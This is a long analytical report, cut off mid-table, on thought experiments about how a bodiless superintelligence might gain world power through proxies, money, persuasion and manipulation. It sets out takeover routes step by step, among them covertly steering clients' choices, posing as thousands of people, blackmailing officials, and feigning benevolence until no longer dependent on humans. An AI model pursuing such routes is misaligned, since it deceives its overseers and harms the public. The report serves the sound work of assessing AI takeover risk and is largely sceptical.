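# How a superintelligence with no body could gain world power: thought experiments without force, miracle technology or mind control

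## The question: how could a mind with no body take power?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for decades that a system far better than people at thinking could end up controlling the world. The objection they almost always meet is that such a system would be a computer program with no hands. It could not arrest anyone, guard a power station or carry a rifle, so it seems strange that it could rule people who can. In *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers, Scott Alexander (2016) gives the usual form of the objection, which is that the system, however clever, is "just one program, sitting in a supercomputer somewhere". On this view, an enemy government might use it to invent weapons, but the danger would then come from the government.

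People who take the risk seriously have mostly answered with stories about how the program might take power. Sceptics' complaints about the early stories led to a stricter kind of thought experiment, in which the system can only send and receive information and cannot use miraculous inventions, mind control or force of its own. The question is whether it could still gain world power.

### What would count as taking power

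A superintelligence here means a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including planning and social skill. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a similar definition in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book, and lists creativity, social intuition and wisdom among the relevant abilities, alongside book-learning. Social skill matters a good deal, because a system like a brilliant mathematician who cannot hold a conversation would probably fail to take power. Many people who find the takeover idea absurd seem to picture a system of that kind.

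A purely intellectual system is one that can act only by exchanging information. It may read, write, talk and trade over a network, but it has no robots, weapons or body. It has world power if it can settle the questions that matter most to it even when everyone else unites against it. This standard is demanding because "everyone else" includes all the world's governments, though the system doesn't need to control minor matters such as who runs a town council.

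Such a system would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other assets large enough to allow complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to its time, so technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might be of little use now. It also says that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a ruler has to be safe from attack afterwards.

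Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposed a weaker threshold, the major strategic advantage. A system has one when it is strong enough to threaten human society with a catastrophe, defined as grave harm to people across the world and at least ten million deaths. An AI attack that killed a large part of humanity and wrecked the AI's own hardware would not be safe, even though the AI would have dominated nobody. Sotala also doubts that such damage requires superintelligence. A system might be mediocre at most things but dangerous at one, such as cyberwarfare or social manipulation, and whoever commands a nuclear arsenal can already start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

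The gap between the two thresholds is especially wide for a system without a body. Such a system runs on machines that people build, power and repair, so a catastrophe on Sotala's scale could easily destroy it too. A story that ends in mass death therefore does not show how the system could gain world power. But a system that falls short of world power is not necessarily safe, since it might still cause such a catastrophe.

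### Molecules by post

The best-known early answer to the objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. In his story, the system first learns how chains of amino acids fold into working molecules (the protein folding problem), well enough to write DNA whose products do a chosen job. It then emails the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that make such molecules to order and deliver them by courier. Next it finds one person it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the contents of the vials. The mixture forms a very primitive molecular machine that accepts further instructions from outside, perhaps as patterns of sound. That machine builds a better one, and each new machine builds a better successor until the system has molecular nanotechnology, which is machinery that assembles things molecule by molecule,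 including more machinery.

This is a rather neat reply to the objection that the system has no hands. The system needs one person to do physical work for an afternoon, and after that it can make its own hands. Nobody has to obey it for long, or even know that it exists.

Yudkowsky did not offer the story as a forecast. In the same chapter, published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he warns that every added detail makes a story less probable, though readers tend to find the detailed version more believable, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. He also thinks that anyone who tries to say what a smarter-than-human system would do is almost certain to suffer a failure of imagination. He considers several metaphors for such a system unreliable, including a gifted person who patents inventions, makes money on the stock market or leads a political bloc,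 and a future civilisation with the technology of a later century. The protein story uses the second metaphor. Stories without nanotechnology mostly use the first, which Yudkowsky trusts no more than the second.

Sceptics thought the story was magic with some chemistry added. A contributor to LessWrong, the forum where many of these arguments took place, complained in *For FAI* of "seeing all the physics swept under the rug", and added that such talk set off "every crackpot alarm". The essay *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* objects more broadly that the superintelligence in these thought experiments has "magical traits far beyond just enhanced intelligence".

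The rude criticism has substance. It is not obvious that thinking harder can replace experiments in chemistry. One standard high-accuracy method for simulating molecules needs computation that grows with roughly the seventh power of their size, so doubling a molecule's size multiplies the work by about 128, and the results still often disagree with laboratory measurements. Nobody has built a molecular factory, so there is no data from one to learn from. The story also depends almost entirely on its last two steps. Accepting that the primitive machine works and can improve itself amounts to accepting the takeover. If readers doubt that, they learn nothing from the courier and the vials about whether a bodiless system could gain power in some other way.

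Part of the first step has since come true. Fortune (2021) reported that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered its AlphaFold 2 system in the field's main prediction contest in 2020, and that the organisers then declared the protein structure problem essentially solved. The critics' general distrust now looks less wise, since a learning system found a way round calculations that seemed hopeless. However, AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that human experimenters had spent decades measuring. It also predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, whereas the story requires finding sequences for proteins that do particular jobs and work together as a factory.

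### The request for better stories

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, asked the public for alternatives. Its *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* quotes the five steps and asks what else a system might do if it had no solution to protein folding and no laboratory to write to. MIRI wanted routes from an internet-connected computer to control of substantial physical resources or manufacturing ability. It particularly wanted routes plausible with technology that "normal scientists would expect in the next 15 years", with little advanced nanotechnology or quantum computing. It also welcomed partial ideas, such as a way to take control of a self-driving car from the internet, which could presumably form part of some scheme.

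MIRI gave two reasons for asking. It wanted to prepare, and it thought a concrete, plausible picture of doom would probably motivate people better than an abstract argument. The second reason drew criticism. One of the first respondents said that MIRI was asking for "scary stories", and that without a couple of pages on the assumed technology, the AI's energy and hardware needs, and its goals, any answer would be "an underpants gnomes kind of a story". The reference is to a television cartoon in which gnomes plan to profit from stealing underpants but have no idea how the theft will lead to profit. Another participant wondered whether MIRI only wanted material for persuasion. A defender pointed out that governments often gather experts to imagine the worst so that they can guard against it. The critic replied that MIRI was not a government and the forum was not a panel of experts.

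The most interesting reply was a parody in which an AI in 1920 earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone. No human with a slide rule can compete, so the AI ends up doing the accounts of every large company and takes over the world. But any society able to build the AI would already have calculators, so nobody would pay it to do arithmetic. In the same way, a world with computers good enough to simulate chemistry would have many people simulating chemistry. AlphaFold somewhat supports this argument. The breakthrough came from a specialised program that wasn't seeking power over anyone, DeepMind published the method, and biologists everywhere now use it. An ability gives power over others only while they lack it, so a story works only if the system has a lead.

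Some respondents did propose routes. The system could run a very successful business, give advice so good that those who ignored it fell behind, break into computers on a huge scale, or threaten the world with disease. The business proposal shows the value of being concrete, because others could check and correct it. Its author imagined that Google's founders had stumbled on an AI that invented their search engine for them, and remarked that Google now controlled a very large proportion of the world's computing resources. One respondent estimated Google's share at two or three per cent of the world's servers, possibly four, and the author withdrew the phrase as overstated. Another asked whether an AI chief executive would really control the firm, or could only do what people let a chief executive do. Readers had much less to correct in the nanotechnology story. They could check its remark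 that some laboratories boasted of filling orders within 72 hours, but it gave no figures for the steps that matter most, in which one molecular machine builds a better one.

One sceptic raised a similar objection to the computer break-ins, noting that the Stuxnet worm allegedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but that nobody could have used it to run the Iranian nuclear programme from abroad and build weapons. World power requires command, which is much harder to achieve than sabotage.

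### Six superpowers

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the same year and approached the matter from the side of abilities. He names six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to a system trying to take control. MIRI ran a reading group on the book, and its post on the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, gives the purpose of each:

- Intelligence amplification, with which the system makes itself smarter.
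- Strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation, for escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do.
- Hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again for escape.
- Technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity, for earning the money that a takeover would cost.

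Five of these need only a computer and a connection. The exception is technology research, because a weapon design is only information until somebody builds the weapon. Yudkowsky's story relies on technology research, but the list suggests that an account of takeover could leave out miraculous inventions and rely on the other five. Bostrom adds that one strength may produce others. For instance, a system very good at AI research might use that skill to give itself the social skills it lacked.

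He calls a power "super" only if the system substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation in that area. In hacking, for example, it must substantially outperform all the world's attackers and defenders together, not just the best human hacker. It is almost true by definition that a system with all six superpowers would be very hard to stop. The open question is whether a system that starts with none of them could acquire one while the rest of the world, with its own computers, was trying to keep up.

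### Lions

All these proposals rest on an analogy with human power over other animals. Bostrom wrote in a 2009 essay that humans owe their position on Earth to their brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. Alexander compares people with lions, which are bigger, stronger and faster. People nevertheless keep lions in zoos, hunt them for sport and hold them near extinction, by means that no lion could understand. If a superintelligence were as far above people in intelligence as people are above lions, its lack of muscle might matter as little as human weakness does.

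AISafety.info, an introductory website, tells a similar story about chimpanzees and adds one about chess. Anyone can predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat an amateur without knowing which moves he will use. The site concedes that this inference holds only where the space of possible strategies is large and complex, and argues that the real world meets this condition. The comparison also assumes that both players start with the same pieces, since even Carlsen could not win with only a king.

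Alexander raises that difficulty himself. Human civilisation is dangerous to lions, but one human dropped among a pack of them "is going to get ripped to shreds", and one superintelligence among eight billion people might fare no better. He replies that the lone human has only grass and lions to work with, while the superintelligence can manipulate all of human civilisation and technology, by social or technical means.

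This is a good reply, but it concedes that intelligence is not power without something to act through. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a similar point in a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*. He argued that brains grew greatly long before humans appeared, with no comparable gain in power, and that a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. A participant in the reading group asked why general intelligence should get the credit for human success, when better ways of storing and passing on knowledge might explain it. Another observed that people had already spread across the planet in the Stone Age, as chimpanzees never did, so raw ability must have mattered even before writing and cities.

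That dispute matters less for a purely intellectual system, which could read the existing culture instead of spending thousands of years building one. People, unlike lions, also understand offers. They take wages from employers they have never met and follow advice from strangers when it works. But they also check accounts, call the police and can build other systems to watch the first one, none of which a lion can do. So the analogy gives some reason to expect that a much greater intelligence would find surprising ways to use the civilisation around it, but very little guidance on whether those ways would be enough to take power.

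Magic returns when Alexander describes what manipulating civilisation might involve. His example of persuasion is Hitler, who used oratory and other people's prejudices to take over much of a continent, though he also needed a party and an army. His technical example is a virus that captures every computer in the world, including those that aim nuclear weapons. He even considers a pattern of buzzes and hums that puts anyone who hears it into an obedient trance. He admits that this sounds silly to him, but argues that nuclear weapons would have sounded silly to lions. The same defence could be made of any device, and a story that may use any device cannot help anyone decide whether the program in the supercomputer is dangerous without such devices.

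## What the rules exclude: force, miracle technology and mind control

A restricted scenario is a takeover story in which the superintelligence may not use miracle technology, mind control or physical force of its own. Miracle technology here means an invention far beyond what scientists expect soon that would settle the contest by itself, such as a self-replicating nanomachine. Mind control means influence that bypasses a person's judgement altogether, so that they cannot refuse. The superintelligence may do anything else that it can do by sending and receiving information.

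The rules are harder to apply than they sound. For example, a system that pays a militia uses no weapons itself, but the militia still shoots people. Writers who have set themselves similar rules exclude different things, and none of the three sets compared below bans force.

### Three sets of rules

The earliest of the three came out of MIRI's request and was posted on LessWrong in June 2014. Its author complained that people who plan for the worst case start to treat a "Godlike AI" as the normal case, so he or she tried to make the takeover as hard as possible. The AI, called CATE (Complete Artificial Takeover Entity), matches the best human in every intellectual pursuit but does not surpass them. It predicts people better than most humans do, but it cannot foresee exactly how a person or organisation will react, and it cannot write an email that makes every reader obey. It can work out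 only obvious extensions of current scientific theories, and it needs computing power, time and real experiments to develop new technology. It also needs a server farm to think, so it cannot hide on a laptop.

CATE gets onto the internet, earns money from odd jobs, and eventually founds a web-hosting company whose staff work remotely and rarely meet the chief executive. The business gives it an excuse to own server farms around the world. The author concludes that an AI doesn't need a body, which would only give its enemies something to destroy, and that its hardest problem is finding enough computing power early on.

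Every step but the last is much more ordinary than vials sent by courier. Once CATE has its servers, the author declares that it has won, arguing that it will now have unprecedented intelligence and technology. The scenario therefore follows the rules while CATE is getting rich, but breaks them when CATE has to beat the world's governments. One reader thought the post would have been better if it had ended after the list of constraints.

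Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, used a simpler limit. His AIs have no bodies, but each can do whatever a human working remotely from a computer could do. He didn't want his argument to depend on superintelligence, so he gave the AIs roughly human abilities and assumed there would be several hundred million copies at the start. But his rule limits only what the AIs start with, so they may later develop advanced weapons, build robots and operate military hardware from a distance. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

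The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed the strictest rules on technology in 2023. His AI is smarter and much faster than people but cannot improve its own design. It also cannot invent anything fundamentally new, which rules out nanotechnology, synthetic biology, new chip designs and mind-control rays. Humans continue their ordinary research, which the AI may encourage or benefit from. A human must also be able to understand the AI's plan. Mowshowitz wrote out such a plan in ten steps and polled Twitter users on each.

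Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did something similar with Sable, the fictional AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they explain that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" and could plausibly have let Sable jump straight to superintelligence. A comprehensible story is easier for readers to check, but it handicaps the AI, because a police force or intelligence agency might also recognise a plan that readers can follow.

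| | LessWrong post, 2014 | Karnofsky, 2022 | Mowshowitz, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Equal to the best human in each pursuit | Roughly human, in vast numbers | Above human, with no self-improvement |
| New technology | Obvious extensions of known science, after experiments | No limit, advanced weapons included | Nothing fundamentally new |
| Influence on people | No message that everyone obeys | No explicit limit | No mind control |
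| Force | No ban; the AI could hijack drones | No ban; remote-controlled weapons count as an option | No ban; the plan ends with the AI killing everyone |

Neither CATE nor any single one of Karnofsky's AIs is a superintelligence in the sense used here, since none greatly exceeds the best humans. If such a system could win without force, miracle technology or mind control, a superintelligence presumably could too. But in both scenarios the AIs win partly by means that these rules forbid, so the conclusions do not automatically carry over to a scenario that follows the rules.

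### Force through other people

A message has no physical effect until a person or machine acts on it. If an armed drone carries out every command the system sends, the drone is the system's own weapon. The usual answers to the no-body objection include such machines. Karnofsky lists remotely operated military equipment. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, defines powerful AI as having no physical body but being able to control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He adds that it could take over machines such as self-driving cars. Both men may well be right about the real danger, but a scenario that gives the system robots cannot show what it could do without them.

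A workable version of the rule requires every physical act to pass through a person who could have refused. That person is a proxy, which means a person or organisation that acts in the physical world on the system's behalf, knowingly or not. The rule still allows the system to use some machines. For example, it may order an experiment that a company runs on a laboratory robot, provided the company's staff can turn the order down, but it may not seize the robot's controls.

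By this standard the paid militia is within the rules. That may seem too generous, but if force by proxies counted as the system's own, no system could ever hold the kind of power that governments hold, and the definition would settle the whole question. Presidents and dictators seldom arrest anyone personally, and Amodei points out that people already do plenty on behalf of others they have never met. The storyteller still has to explain why the militia's armed members keep obeying an unarmed paymaster when they could take the money and go home, or sell the paymaster to the government. A national army could probably defeat them anyway. A story that leaves these problems out has only replaced the forbidden robots with a militia.

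Advising a general is easier to allow, since the general already commands troops and can ignore the advice. If the advice had been right twenty times in a row and the general had stopped checking it, the system would be deciding where the army goes. But the force would still not be the system's own, because the soldiers obey the general, who could disregard the next message.

Blackmail is harder to classify. A threat to publish an official's secrets requires only information, but it is not persuasion in the ordinary sense. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents sway one another, distinguishes persuasion, which succeeds when the target comes to prefer the requested action, from coercion, which works by threatening and imposing costs that change the target's incentives. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*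 (2018), arranged methods of influence on a "spectrum of force" that runs from outright compulsion through coercion to manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests. He drew the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act somewhere around manipulation or persuasion. Coercion falls on the forcing side, so for Feinberg a coerced official has been forced to act even without physical violence.

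The restricted scenario needs a narrower definition of force, one that excludes bodily force but permits pressure such as blackmail. A blackmailed official can still confess, resign or go to the police, and some would.

The answer changes when the threat is physical. One respondent to MIRI's *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* suggested that an AI could subdue mankind by showing that it had hidden deadly pathogens. The AI would need a weapon and a way to release it, so the story has to explain who made the weapon and why they agreed. A bluff would be within the rules, but governments would have good reason to ask for proof.

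### Better chips and faster research

An invention counts as miracle technology if scientists do not expect it soon and it would settle the contest by itself. A somewhat better computer chip meets neither condition. Someone has to manufacture it in a factory the system does not own, and other buyers can use it too. Mowshowitz bans new chip designs anyway, perhaps because a series of better chips could allow some of the self-improvement he had excluded.

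Some authors restrict the AI's own design instead. Gwern's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* uses only known kinds of neural network and the known effects of making them larger. The video channel AI in Context retold the Sable story with an AI closer to a scaled-up version of current language models. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the retelling explains that the channel's makers wanted to show that a risky scenario doesn't necessarily need a breakthrough in how AI works. These restrictions limit how the system becomes capable but put little limit on what it may invent afterwards, so a story can follow them and still include quite far-fetched inventions.

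The rule against miracle technology is hardest to apply to ordinary research done faster. MIRI asked for technology that normal scientists would expect within 15 years, and such forecasts presumably assume human researchers. Amodei's powerful AI works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If research were nothing but thinking, 15 years of it would take 18 months at the lower speed and about eight weeks at the higher. No single result would be surprising, but a system that had all of them while everyone else had none might hold a decisive strategic advantage. The writer of such a story could still truthfully say that it contained no miracle technology.

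Cells take time to grow and factories take time to build, and Amodei accepts that the response time of the physical world may limit his AI. If half of those 15 years went on experiments that nobody could hurry, even infinitely fast thinking would leave seven and a half years of waiting. The real fraction must vary a great deal between technologies, and there is no agreed way to work it out. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes estimating how long a superintelligence would take to develop a given technology, or what resources it would need, and says that almost nobody is working on this.

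CATE's rule is probably the best available for now. The system may do research if scientists already expect the result, and if the story includes the experiments, materials and time needed to get it. Ten inventions in a month would count as miracle technology, even if scientists expected each one. The system must also keep its lead somehow, because its suppliers and customers will see the new products and copy them.

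### The charming correspondent

Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a trance-inducing hum, but also the much more familiar "charming sociopaths", who win friends and followers without normal human emotions. A superintelligence with that kind of charm might write to a senior official every day for two years, remembering everything he had told it and never getting tired or cross. It would understand his hopes and fears, and by the end he would do more or less whatever it asked. It is not obvious whether this would count as mind control.

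The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "global manipulation" from ordinary manipulation. Global manipulation, which philosophers who write about free will often imagine, reprograms most or all of a person's mental states by supernatural intervention, brain engineering or radical indoctrination. Ordinary manipulation is what people do to each other all the time. In the encyclopedia's example, Irving has failed to change Tonya's plans by giving her good reasons, so he might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants her to do, make her feel guilty, nag, or lead her to doubt her own judgement. Tonya may find these tactics hard to resist, but none of them completely bypasses her ability to think about what to do.

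The hum clearly counts as global manipulation, while the correspondent seems much more like Irving. Real techniques also give little support to the idea of a hum. The encyclopedia's entry describes popular belief in the power of hypnosis and subliminal advertising as almost certainly "wildly exaggerated".

In this report, persuasion means changing beliefs or choices through reasons, evidence or appeals that the person can still reject. Manipulation exploits weaknesses in a person's judgement, usually covertly, but the person can still refuse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between rational persuasion, which succeeds only when the evidence withstands the target's scrutiny, and manipulation, which deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about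 this distinction in practice.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Some define it as influence that bypasses reason, but very few everyday tactics bypass reason completely. Others define it as trickery, which leaves out nagging, since the target usually knows what is going on. A third group defines it as pressure that falls short of coercion, which leaves out confidence tricks. Shlomo Cohen, in a recent book that the encyclopedia discusses, argues that there is no clear boundary between manipulative and non-manipulative influence.

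A restricted scenario permits both persuasion and manipulation, so it doesn't need a boundary between them. It does need to separate manipulation, which the target can refuse, from mind control, which the target can't. An observer sees only who gave in, so one test is whether the influence would fail if the target knew more, wanted something else or talked it over with a friend. This is better than the rough test suggested by CATE's inability to write an email that everyone obeys, which is that influence that works on everybody must be mind control. "Your house is on fire" works on nearly everybody because it is an excellent reason to leave. It fails on a person who can see that the house is not burning, whereas the hum would work on that person too.

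The rules allow the correspondent because the official can still refuse. If he learned that his friend was a machine writing equally warm letters to five hundred other officials, he might well stop replying. But manipulation can wear down the power to refuse. If Irving makes Tonya doubt her own judgement for long enough, she could still say no in principle but would hardly ever do so, and indoctrination is already on the list of global methods. The difference between manipulation and mind control is therefore one of degree. The target has some protection because a purely intellectual system cannot lock him in a room, so he can close the laptop, sleep on it and ask his wife.

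One official might believably give in to charm, but a story in which every general, judge and banker gives in is effectively using mind control, even if each persuasive letter obeys the rule on its own.

### What the rules leave in place

The three prohibitions still leave the AI with many advantages. Mowshowitz stipulates that his AI is already loose on the internet, runs much faster than people, can copy itself and aims to kill everybody. CATE also begins with internet access and a wish to make itself safe from humans, and it escapes its makers in the first step without much difficulty. Karnofsky relies more on the number of AIs than on their speed. He argues for their freedom instead of assuming it, and says they would have to find property and servers that humans could not shut down. But he asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that coordinate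 to overthrow them, which rules out one of humanity's most obvious defences, using some AIs against the others. Mowshowitz does not make this assumption. His AI has to prevent rival systems from being created, and he regards this as the crucial step.

Critics say that the thought experiments reach their conclusion mainly because of these concessions, and they have a good case. Real AI systems run on machines whose owners can inspect them, restrict them or switch them off. A system that is free of its owner has already overcome the people best placed to stop it. The sceptic who brought up the underpants gnomes had a similar worry about unstated assumptions. Mowshowitz more or less agrees that the concessions matter this much, since he thinks that people who face a hostile superintelligence on the internet have "so obviously already lost once". But he concludes that they should stop expecting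 to win the next time.

Hostile intent is just as large an assumption. Amodei thinks a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, and that the key question is whether it would. He is wary of arguments that AI will inevitably seek power, because they tend to assume that a system pursues one narrow goal with complete consistency. The models his company studies seem to him psychologically messier than that.

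Defenders reply that the experiment tests only the last step of a longer argument. One reader told Mowshowitz that the murderous goal was unnecessary, since an indifferent AI could destroy people without aiming to. Mowshowitz answered that he had included it to avoid arguments about motive, because he wanted to isolate different objections. Other work covers the earlier steps. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, for example, follows events from an AI company's training of a powerful model to a takeover, assuming that nobody takes more than basic and obvious precautions.

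The chance of a takeover is the product of four probabilities: that someone builds such a system, that it is hostile if built, that it then gets free, and that it then wins. Suppose, for illustration, that the first three are 50, 20 and 20 per cent. The total is then 1.8 per cent if a free and hostile system would win nine times in ten, and 0.2 per cent if it would win one time in ten. A restricted scenario can move a reader from one of these totals to the other, but it doesn't help estimate the first three probabilities.

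The steps are less separate than this suggests, however. Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, argues that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the AIs could take over very easily and by many paths. Without that assumption, the decision whether to try is much more complicated, because an AI might fail and could then lose whatever it would have gained by cooperating. The chance of success therefore affects the chance that an AI tries at all, so a reader who becomes convinced that the last step is hard has some reason to lower their estimate for hostile action too.

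## Complete routes, step by step

Most takeover stories cover only part of the route, such as how a system might get rich or sway an election. A complete route has to run from a computer to world power, and it should be clear at each step what the system has gained and whom it still depends on. The three routes below are complete, at least in outline, and none needs nanomachines. They differ a good deal in who is in charge.

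### The adviser

The shortest route takes up a few sentences of a reply to MIRI's *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*. The AI gives free advice to anyone who asks, and the advice is good enough to win over most of them. The people and organisations that follow it prosper and become much more powerful than those that don't. The respondent concludes that the AI "effectively gains control of the world".

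This route follows the restricted rules almost perfectly. The AI has no weapons or inventions and doesn't need to lie. It affects the physical world only when somebody asks it a question, likes the answer and acts on it.

At first the AI gains only an audience, and it depends on the owner of its servers to let it keep talking. But people who want advice have to describe their problems, so an adviser with millions of clients would soon know which companies were short of cash and which ministers had fallen out, and it would often have heard both sides. Next it gains a reputation, which depends on clients carrying out its advice competently and on luck, since even excellent advice about business or politics sometimes turns out badly.

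The adviser's clients then have to overtake everyone else, which could take a long time. If, for illustration, they began with 5 per cent of the world economy and grew by 10 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, they would need about 45 years to reach half of it. At 20 per cent a year they would still need about 19. The route is quicker if outsiders see the results and start asking for advice themselves, so its speed depends mostly on how fast people come to trust the adviser. Speed seems to matter because someone else may build a comparable system in the meantime. Once a second adviser gives equally good advice, clients can compare the two, and neither has much power over them. Another participant in the thread thought that speed hardly mattered, because an immortal system could wait 50, 100 or 500 years, but that seems right only if no comparable system appears while it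 waits.

To speed this up, the respondent suggested that the AI could advise only those who refuse to deal with organisations that ignore it. This boycott would be hard to time. Early on, a client who joined would have to give up nearly all of its suppliers and customers, which would probably cost more than the advice was worth. By the time most of the economy was taking the advice, clients would lose little by joining, but the AI would no longer need the boycott much. The boycott could help in between, but it would show everyone that the helpful adviser wanted something.

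The larger difficulty is calling this "control", since people follow the adviser because they benefit from doing so. If it told a bank to hand over its reserves, the bank would refuse, and would probably be more suspicious of its next piece of advice. World power has to withstand everyone else's united opposition, but people who had united against the adviser would presumably have stopped taking its advice, leaving it with only what it had heard about people.

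A subtler adviser could do better. Clients often have several options that are about equally good for them, and they wouldn't notice if the AI always recommended the one that suited it best. It might steer a hospital towards one computer supplier over another, or a party towards one of two equally electable candidates. Over millions of such choices, the AI could shape the world considerably without giving anyone bad advice. It might even make its clients unable to manage without it. But the respondent's version contains none of this, and a story that relied on it would have to explain why nobody compared the advice they received.

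The same respondent offered another route as the more benevolent option, and this time explained where the force would come from. The AI makes a fortune on the financial markets, founds its own country, runs it extremely well and gives citizenship to anyone who joins. When the country is strong enough, it conquers the world with the genuine support of most people, and the result is an AI monarchy.

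Here the AI depends on many more people. High-speed trading is crowded, and firms pay for computers next to the exchange and fast radio links, so even a brilliant newcomer would need capital to start. Founding a country, which the scenario covers in four words, is probably harder than any step before it and would require an existing state to give up land. The soldiers would have to be willing to fight for a ruler they had never seen. If they were free to refuse, the conquest would not break the rule against the AI using force of its own.

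In a third proposal in the thread, the AI could hide by posing as thousands of people. They could write a hundred popular blogs, take freelance jobs online, invest in promising companies by email or by phone with a simulated voice, and vouch for one another. The companies' founders would believe they had found a wise investor and would unknowingly act as the AI's proxies. The AI would depend on banks to keep its accounts open. The participant expected any trouble with banks to "quickly get sorted out", but this is optimistic because banks employ people to find out who owns an account.

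The same participant added that such an AI would have a strong interest in preventing large wars, climate change and power failures, because people maintain the machines it runs on. It might therefore behave like a benefactor for decades, and observers could then learn very little from its good behaviour about what it would do once it no longer needed people.

### The Omega Team

The adviser works alone, but in a longer story by the physicist Max Tegmark, the system has owners who tell it what to do. "The Tale of the Omega Team" is the prelude to *Life 3.0* (2017), his book on the future of AI. The Omegas are a small group inside a company that makes its money from narrow AI, meaning programs that do one kind of job. They are trying to build general AI, which has always been the chief executive's dream. Most of their colleagues think they are decades away from success but indulge them because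 the research brings the company prestige. These low expectations give the Omegas cover, even within their own company.

The Omegas succeed, and keep their system, Prometheus, confined. *Prometheus Wired*, Impett's essay for *New Left Review*, outlines what follows. Prometheus first earns money for the company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses pay small sums for small online tasks. This depends on customers who care whether the work is correct and don't much mind who did it. It is probably the most believable first step in any of the routes, because customers don't have to trust Prometheus or even know that it exists. But the income can't exceed what customers will spend on such tasks, so the company soon needs something else to sell.

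The company next makes computer-generated films and publishes them on a service resembling Netflix. The films need no actors, cameras or factories, and a popular one can reach millions of viewers for little more than the cost of reaching the first thousand. The company now depends on public taste. If a film fails, the company can make another, and it has presumably learned something about what people like.

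The story then moves from screens to physical technology. Prometheus writes research reports, and the company passes them to human researchers a little at a time, which sets off a boom in new products. The company gains an industrial base and comes to depend on engineers, factories and suppliers. The slow release matters because fifty breakthroughs in one week would attract journalists and intelligence agencies. This stage comes closest to breaking the rule against miracle technology. People do the laboratory work and manufacturing, as the rule requires, but a boom from a single source suggests inventions well ahead of what other scientists expected.

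The company then uses online media to influence elections, and finally creates a world state that it runs itself. SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0* describes this stage as "subtle manipulation of the human mind" through changes in national and international news. The company depends on audiences to believe its news, on voters to act on it, and on existing governments to hand over their powers without a fight. Persuading election winners to dissolve their own states would be harder than winning elections in many countries, because the newly elected leaders would have the most to give up.

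Humans direct all of this. They choose the businesses, hire the staff and decide which reports to release, while Prometheus does the thinking. The tale therefore shows how a few people might take over the world using a bodiless system, not how such a system might do so by itself. Someone who thinks the danger from a clever program lies with whoever controls it could accept the whole story and see it as support for that view.

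Because humans direct Prometheus, it also avoids several problems that the adviser had. A company can open bank accounts, sign leases, employ thousands of people and go to court without looking strange. The employees obey because they have ordinary jobs. Prometheus doesn't have to escape or hide from its owners, because they want it to succeed.

It is less clear whether other people would let one company get so far. In the discussion of MIRI's *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a sceptic asked how any company could gain control of so much without breaking anti-monopoly laws, and added that the United States government spent more in a year than the ten largest companies were worth together. Those companies are now worth several times the annual federal budget, but governments still make the laws and can break up a company however much it is worth. The Omegas seem to rely on winning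 politicians over before they become alarmed. The timing would be difficult, because a company that owned the most popular films, the newest technology and the leading news channels would be an obvious target well before it had won enough elections to protect itself.

According to Impett, Tegmark insists that Prometheus would be bound to escape its owners' control eventually. The timing would greatly affect how hard it was for Prometheus to take power. If it escaped during the Mechanical Turk stage, it would have to build up everything for itself. If it waited until the world state existed, a single government would already be in place, staffed by people used to acting on Prometheus's reports. A patient system might therefore do best by serving its owners well for years. It would still need those officials to follow it once the owners objected, and the tale's account of how the owners won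 power gives no reason to think the officials would.

### Ten steps and a poll

Mowshowitz's plan involves no owners and no pretence of benevolence. He polled Twitter users on its ten steps one at a time, asking whether each would work if the earlier ones had. They could answer yes (a chance above 90 per cent), probably (above 50 per cent) or probably not, or just view the results. He named only the steps, so the gains and dependencies in the table are what those steps appear to imply.

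| Step | What the AI gains | Whom it depends on | How people voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Get more resources, including a lot of money | Money and computing power | Customers, banks, owners of computers | Little doubt |
| 2. Get people to do what it wants, for money or otherwise | Hands | Workers | Less doubt than at step 1 |
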